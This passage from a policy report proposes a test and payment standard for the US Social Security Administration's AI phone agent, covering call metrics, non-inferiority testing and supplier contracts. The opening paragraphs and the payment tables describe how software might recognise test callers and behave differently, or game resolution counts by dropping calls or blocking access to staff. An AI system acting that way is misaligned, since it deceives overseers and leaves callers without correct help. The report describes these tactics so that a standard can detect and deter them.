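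Companies can also game a test in simpler ways. Under the Chinese standard, developers compile their own test questions, so they could choose questions their model already handles well. A supplier that learned which telephone numbers the testers used could send those calls to its best staff. The caption working group's plan to keep its recordings secret while in use would prevent some of this, but a system that handles thousands of calls may still learn to recognise unusual ones.

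Test callers would therefore have to resemble ordinary claimants. They would need to call without warning from ordinary numbers, at both busy and quiet times, and to hesitate or leave out details as real people do. If the software looks up claimants' records, the testers would also need records with a plausible history of addresses, jobs and earlier claims, because an empty file created the previous week would reveal that they were testers.

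The regulator could then compare the test results with an expert review of real calls. Suppose the software answers 97 per cent of 400 test calls correctly but only 88 per cent of 400 real ones. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The test questions might be too easy, or the software might be recognising the testers. To find out which, the regulator could turn some of the real calls into test scripts, with the personal details changed. If the software still answered 97 per cent of these correctly, easy questions would not explain the gap, and the regulator would have good reason to suspect that the software was treating testers differently.

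## A worked standard for an automated benefits phone line

People who call the national number of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement, disability and survivor benefits, now reach a mediating AI system first. The agency introduced it in April 2025. An automated voice asks how it can help, and the software answers 74 frequently asked questions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's audit *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). Older automated services on the same line let callers check on a claim or order a replacement Medicare card. During office hours, callers can say "agent" to ask for an employee. If the estimated wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call them back.

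### How the agency counts its calls

The line received about 94 million calls in fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025:

| Outcome | Calls | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation handled the call | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled the call | 33 million | 35% |
| The call ended before the caller got help | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller heard a busy message | 3 million | 3% |

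The figure for automation is probably too high. Until April 2025 the Social Security Administration counted automated responses instead of calls, so someone who asked about replacing a card and then about an office's location was counted twice. A table from the agency lists 24.7 million self-service callers from October 2024 to April 2025, or 42 per cent of calls received, and 13.2 million, or 27 per cent, for the same months a year later. The change in counting probably caused much of that fall.

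The percentage also depends on what the agency divides by. Those 13.2 million callers were 27 per cent of calls received but 37 per cent of callers served, because the second figure excludes callers who gave up or heard a busy message. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the agency's press releases, gives the agency's fiscal 2026 figure as 40 per cent of calls, though that looks more like a share of callers served.

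Neither of the Social Security Administration's resolution rates measures how many people got what they needed. In 2025, 87 per cent of survey respondents said the first contact had resolved their issue, but the agency offers the survey only after a call with an employee, which excludes callers who dealt only with automation. In January 2026 the agency announced that technology allowed 90 per cent of calls to be "resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks" (Social Security Administration, 2026). That figure includes callbacks, which connect callers with an employee but may not resolve their issue.

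The published waiting time has a similar problem. The agency reports an "average speed of answer" of about 15 minutes for fiscal 2025, but this figure counts callers who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. The 23.8 million callers who received a callback waited an average of 108.6 minutes for it. The other 9.3 million callers who reached an employee stayed on hold for an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Weighted by the number of callers, the average wait to reach a person was (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) ÷ 33.1, or about 95 minutes, which is about six times the published average.

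The inspector general recalculated the Social Security Administration's figures and found them accurate, which the agency publicised in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). But the definition used to calculate those figures left out most of the time callers spent waiting.

Service did improve. By September 2025 the average hold had fallen to 19 minutes and the average wait for a callback to 62 minutes. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026. The average would be 0.6 minutes if every caller got through in 36 seconds, but also if 98 callers in 100 accepted a callback at once and the other two held for half an hour. The agency stopped publishing callback times in 2025, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

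Some of the improvement came from moving staff. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line. Between October 2025 and April 2026, employees served 31 per cent more callers on the national line than a year earlier, but 23 per cent fewer on field office lines. Across both, the number of callers who spoke to an employee rose by about 6 per cent.

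### What callers found

There is little evidence about the AI agent's answers. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, called the line about 25 times in autumn 2025. On some calls the agent could not answer basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits, and on others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for people with little money. When AARP asked how to estimate a benefit, the agent recommended the agency's website, and when asked again, it explained how to apply. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* acknowledges that these calls were not a scientific test.

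A client of Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, a legal aid group, asked the automated agent whether the agency had processed her overpayment appeal. It told her about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. Other clients lost the connection when the agent treated their questions as answered. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at the group, also told AARP that the agent had improved dramatically since its launch.

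KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that a former Social Security employee called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments. He got stock answers, and pressing keys did nothing, until a glitch put him through to an employee. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team had worked on such a system but wanted to clean up the policy data behind it first. Senator Warren said the new tool made it nearly impossible to get help for someone who needs a sign language interpreter.

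These accounts show which mistakes a tester should look for, but not how common those mistakes are, and they all date from the agent's first months. The agency routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls, so it could use them to calculate an error rate.

### Choosing the comparator

The standard that follows is an illustration. No agency or regulator has proposed it, and its thresholds and prices are assumptions.

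The most useful comparator is the agency's own staff, working on the same kinds of call in the same months. Past figures give a rough idea of how often employees are right:

| Calls handled by employees | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Fiscal 1999 | 81.8% service accuracy |
| Fiscal 2007 | 86.5% service accuracy |
| 200 recorded calls, 2020-21 | 170 without error (85%) |

The first figure comes from the SSA Office of the Inspector General (OIG), the second from GAO, Congress's auditor, and the third from the OIG's *Controls over the Social Security Administration’s National 800-number Service* (2023). Of the 30 calls with errors in that last sample, 19 had service errors, ten involved employees breaking the rules on access to personal information, and one involved an employee's conduct. If only service errors count, employees handled 90.5 per cent of the calls correctly. The calculations below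 therefore assume 90 per cent, though the sample came from calls that managers had picked to observe.

The staff result can get worse. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a research group, counts more than 3,000 fewer employees helping visitors and callers after a year of cuts. If short-staffed employees make more mistakes, the automated system can match them more easily. The standard should therefore use the current staff result or the result from before the system's launch, whichever is higher.

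Each new version of the software should also be compared with the staff figure, not with the previous version's. If each version may score up to 2 percentage points below the last, accuracy could fall from 90 to 80 per cent in five updates, with every update passing.

### What callers need and how to measure it

A caller to a benefits line has three needs, each with its own measure: to get the matter settled correctly and without undue delay, to learn of any benefit she is entitled to, and to reach a person when the software can't help.

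| Function | Measure | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settle the matter | Share of matters resolved correctly | At most 2 percentage points below staff |
| Settle it soon | Time from first call to resolution, including repeat calls | Median and slowest 5 per cent no longer than with staff |
| Avoid wrongful refusal | Share of entitled callers told that they don't qualify or can't apply | At most 1 point above staff |
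| Reach a person | Time from asking for an employee to speaking to one | 80% within 10 minutes and 99% within an hour |

A matter counts as correctly resolved if the answer or action follows the benefit rules and any promised follow-up happens within 30 days. The follow-up condition matters because the 2023 audit found that employees elsewhere in SSA could close a work request from the phone line without doing the work. Some people had to call again about the same problem. A reviewer who listened only to their first calls would have marked those matters as correctly resolved.

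A callback ends the wait for a person only when an employee is speaking to the caller. A caller who hangs up before then, or whose callback the agency cancels, counts as not having reached anyone. This rule would change the SSA's figures because the agency cancels all outstanding callbacks at the end of each day. Callers waited an average of 62 minutes for a callback in September 2025, so the SSA's line would almost certainly have failed the one-hour limit. The FCC's video relay rule has no such limit on the longest waits.

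The 1-point allowance for wrongful refusals may be too generous. If employees wrongly turn away 2 per cent of entitled callers, the allowance would permit a 50 per cent increase, or 10,000 more people for every million entitled callers. A half-point allowance would be safer, but the test would need about 9,700 calls from entitled people in each group instead of 2,400.

### Testing that the AI is not materially worse

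Testing whether two results differ, as most statistical comparisons do, is unsuitable for a safeguard. A small test will rarely find a difference, so an agency could pass by testing very few calls. If employees resolve 90 of 100 calls correctly and the AI resolves 82 of 100, the gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the AI is at least 2 points worse than staff, and the AI passes only if the results make that assumption implausible. In a one-sided 5 per cent test, a system that really is 2 points worse has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The number of calls needed in each arm, meaning the staff group or the AI group, is approximately:

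n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [pₛ(1 − pₛ) + pₐ(1 − pₐ)] ÷ d²

Here pₛ and pₐ are the true shares of calls that staff and the AI resolve correctly, and d is the allowance. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent error rate. The figure 0.842 gives the test 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of passing a system that is exactly as good as staff. If both are right 90 per cent of the time:

n = 6.185 × (0.09 + 0.09) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,800

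Suppose staff and the AI each handle 2,800 calls, and staff resolve 2,520 correctly. The AI passes if it resolves 2,510 correctly but fails if it resolves 2,490. Although the lower score is only 1.1 percentage points below the staff's, the true gap could easily be more than 2 points.

At this size, one in five systems that match the staff would still fail. Raising the power to 95 per cent would reduce that to one in 20 but require about 4,900 calls in each arm. A supplier can also reduce this risk by building better software. An AI that is really 1 point better than staff would pass the smaller test more than 98 per cent of the time.

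The Social Security Administration could manage a test of 2,800 calls. In a statement with figures for fiscal 2012, it described monitoring about 3,000 randomly chosen employee calls a year, a practice it began in 1989. By contrast, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the Internal Revenue Service, reviewed 200 recorded calls for *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026). It found inaccurate information in 14 and some failure of service in 52. The auditors planned for a precision of plus or minus 6 points, enough to find common problems but much too coarse to check a 2-point allowance.

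The two groups of callers must also be alike. People who ask for an employee probably have harder problems than people who stay with the AI, so comparing their results would make the AI look better than it is. During the test, the phone system should therefore assign callers at random to start with the AI or with an employee. Callers who start with the AI could still ask for an employee, but their results would stay in the AI group because the test measures how well people fare when they start with the AI.

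Counting callers who switch to an employee in the AI group's score can hide part of the software's shortfall. If employees are right 90 per cent of the time, the software is right 86 per cent of the time and half of its callers switch to an employee, the AI group scores 88 per cent, so a 4-point shortfall appears as 2 points. The tester should also publish the accuracy rate for calls that stayed with the software, with a warning that these are probably the easier ones.

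### Protecting small groups

As with captions, a good average can hide poor service to a minority. If people with speech disabilities make up 2 per cent of callers, and the software resolves only half of their calls but 91 per cent of everyone else's, it still scores 90.2 per cent overall, slightly better than the staff.

A random sample of 2,800 calls would include about 56 from this group. With so few, the test could reliably rule out only a gap of about 14 points or more. To apply the 2-point test to the group by random sampling, the tester would need 2,783 ÷ 0.02, or about 139,000 calls in each arm. The SSA receives enough calls, but experts would have to mark them. At 15 minutes a call, marking both arms would take almost 70,000 hours, or about 35 people working for a year, compared with 1,400 hours for the main test.

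Random sampling is therefore impractical for small groups. The tester should recruit members of the group to make test calls, or select more real calls from people who have told the agency about a disability or asked for another language. The tester then needs about 2,800 calls from the group in each arm. If that is too many, a 5-point allowance would cut the number to about 450, but the group would have weaker protection than other callers.

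Testing many groups also raises the chance that an adequate system will fail. If ten groups each have a separate test with 80 per cent power, a system that serves all of them as well as staff do has only an 11 per cent chance of passing every test (0.8¹⁰), assuming the results are independent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would take about 7,000 calls in each arm for each group. A rule that needs fewer calls is to collect more from a group after a first failure, and to impose penalties only if the second test confirms the problem.

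An agency can find some problems without sampling. TIGTA (2026) found that the English version of an IRS chatbot let people type their own questions but the Spanish version did not, and it recommended adding the feature. The standard should require the agency to check that every version of the line offers the same functions before counting calls.

For very small groups, such as deafblind people with a particular speech pattern, no affordable test will show that the software works. The agency can guarantee that an employee handles their calls from the start, much as advocates for caption users asked the FCC to do. It would need to offer this to anyone who asks, because requiring proof of disability would turn away some of the people the guarantee is for.

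### The tester and the consequences of failure

The agency should not choose the tester, because it benefits from a good result. For the SSA, the inspector general is an obvious candidate, with its own budget for the work and experts in benefit rules to grade the calls. Its 2025 audit checked the agency's telephone figures, so a law or a request from Congress would have to extend its work to checking whether the answers were right.

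TIGTA has run a similar test in person, making surprise visits to IRS walk-in centres and asking one of three set tax questions. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*, employees gave a wrong answer to a question about a spouse's share of a refund on 20 visits. Security guards refused entry on nine visits, which the auditors could report because they had arrived as ordinary taxpayers would. Test calls to an automated line would work the same way, and a review of real calls would guard against software that recognises the testers.

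The consequences should protect callers first and punish the supplier second:

- The tester publishes every result, including those for small groups, within 30 days.
- If the system fails on one kind of question, the agency sends those calls to employees until the software passes a new test.
- If the whole line fails twice in a row, callers start with an employee by default.
- Anyone whom the line wrongly turned away may claim from the date of her first call.
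- The agency contacts misinformed callers whom the review identifies.

An agency that has dismissed its phone staff could not comply with an order to send calls back to employees, and a regulator would hesitate to issue one that left callers with no service. The standard should therefore set a minimum number of trained staff before the system starts, based on how many calls they would have to take if the system failed on the most common type of question.

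### What to pay the supplier for

An agency that buys its AI agent from a company must decide what to pay for. Relay providers were paid by the minute, and some billed for minutes they had made up. A benefits line could avoid that by paying for each call, each call closed without staff, or each resolution that an independent reviewer has verified.

Take 10,000 people who each have one problem. Supplier A's software resolves 8,000 of the problems correctly and passes the other 2,000 callers to employees. Supplier B's software never passes anyone on. It resolves 7,000 problems and gives 3,000 people a wrong answer. Of those, 2,000 ring again and get another wrong answer. At $1 a unit, the suppliers earn:

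| Payment for | Supplier A | Supplier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each call | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Each call closed by software | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Each verified resolution | $8,000 | $7,000 |

Only payment for verified resolutions favours the better supplier. It is also the most expensive to administer, and a supplier could still exploit it.

| Payment for | How to earn more without helping | Records that reveal it |
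| --- | --- | --- |
| Each call | Drop calls, or answer one question at a time so that people ring back | Repeat calls about the same claim, and which side ended each call |
| Each call closed | Hang up after any answer, refer callers to a website, or make employees hard to reach | Ignored requests for a person, and later calls or visits to an office |
| Each verified resolution | Keep easy calls and pass on hard ones, answer when unsure, or split one problem into several | Transfers by type of question, results from test callers, and the claim file |

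Public agencies' records already have these weaknesses, even without a supplier trying to exploit them. The SSA double counted automated responses, which would have doubled some bills under a contract that paid for each response. IRS employees can close a live chat with the code "resolved or deflected", which covers both satisfied taxpayers and those sent to another department. A supplier paid for closed chats could use that code for almost any chat.

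The IRS records have other faults. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) found 635,684 resolution codes for 613,056 chats in 2023 and 2024, because employees had given some chats several codes and others none. One employee appeared to be handling 603 chats at once on a system that allows three, probably because employees had left chats open, which also distorted the recorded chat lengths. If an agency paid from such records, neither side could prove how much the agency owed.

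### A draft payment clause

If the contract pays only for verified resolutions, the supplier earns nothing whether it passes a caller to an employee or gives a wrong answer, so it might as well let the software answer every question. The contract also has to pay for good handovers and charge the supplier for mistakes.

Suppose a correct resolution earns the supplier $1, a handover earns 40 cents and a wrong answer costs $5. If p is the chance that the software's answer is right, answering earns an average of p − 5(1 − p) dollars, which equals 40 cents when p is 0.9. The supplier therefore earns more by handing over any call on which the software is less than 90 per cent likely to be right. Below that level, an employee would probably do better than the software. Under these terms, Supplier A earns $8,800. Supplier B would earn $7,000 but lose $15,000 for its 3,000 mistakes, so it gets nothing.

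The main terms could be these:

- The unit of payment is one matter for one person, however many calls it takes within 30 days.
- A correct resolution earns $1. A handover earns 40 cents, but only if the caller reaches an employee within the time limit. The supplier forfeits $5 for each wrong answer or wrongful refusal, down to a total payment of zero for the quarter.
- Each quarter the independent tester marks 2,800 randomly chosen matters, and the agency applies the results to all of them.
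- The supplier logs every request for a person, every transfer, which side ended each call and which version of the software answered. It keeps recordings for at least 90 days, under the agency's privacy rules.
- A matter in the sample with missing records counts as a wrong answer.
- The supplier may challenge a mark before a separate panel, and the agency pays the undisputed amount on time.
- Nobody at the agency or the supplier may earn a bonus for keeping callers away from employees.

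The 90-day period leaves time to check the claim file after 30 days and settle any dispute. The IRS keeps its call recordings for only 60 days. The rule on missing records is harsh, but without it a supplier could lose the recordings of its worst calls.

Marking only a sample makes verification affordable but leaves the payment partly to chance. If the software resolves 80 per cent of a million matters, hands over 16 per cent and gets 4 per cent wrong, the supplier should earn $664,000. With 2,800 marked matters, chance could move the payment by about $44,000 in either direction. These differences should roughly even out over several quarters, but a small supplier might need a larger sample or a payment averaged over a year.

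The handover fee could reward a supplier for bad software, since one whose system transferred all 10,000 callers to employees would earn $4,000 for doing little more than greeting them. The agency should be free to end the contract if the software resolves fewer than an agreed share of simple questions, as measured by test callers. It should not set a maximum number of transfers, because a supplier near the limit would start refusing people who ask for an employee.

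A flat $5 charge, like word error rate, counts every mistake equally. Heavier charges for serious mistakes would be fairer to callers, but the reviewers would have to agree on which mistakes are serious. Wrongful refusals are the best place to start because reviewers can often confirm them from the claim file.

The clause gives the supplier a reason to be accurate but does not change the agency's incentives. If the agency keeps the money that a supplier forfeits, it saves once on the contract and again on any benefit that a misinformed caller never claims. The law that authorises the line should require the agency to spend forfeited payments on employees who answer the phone.
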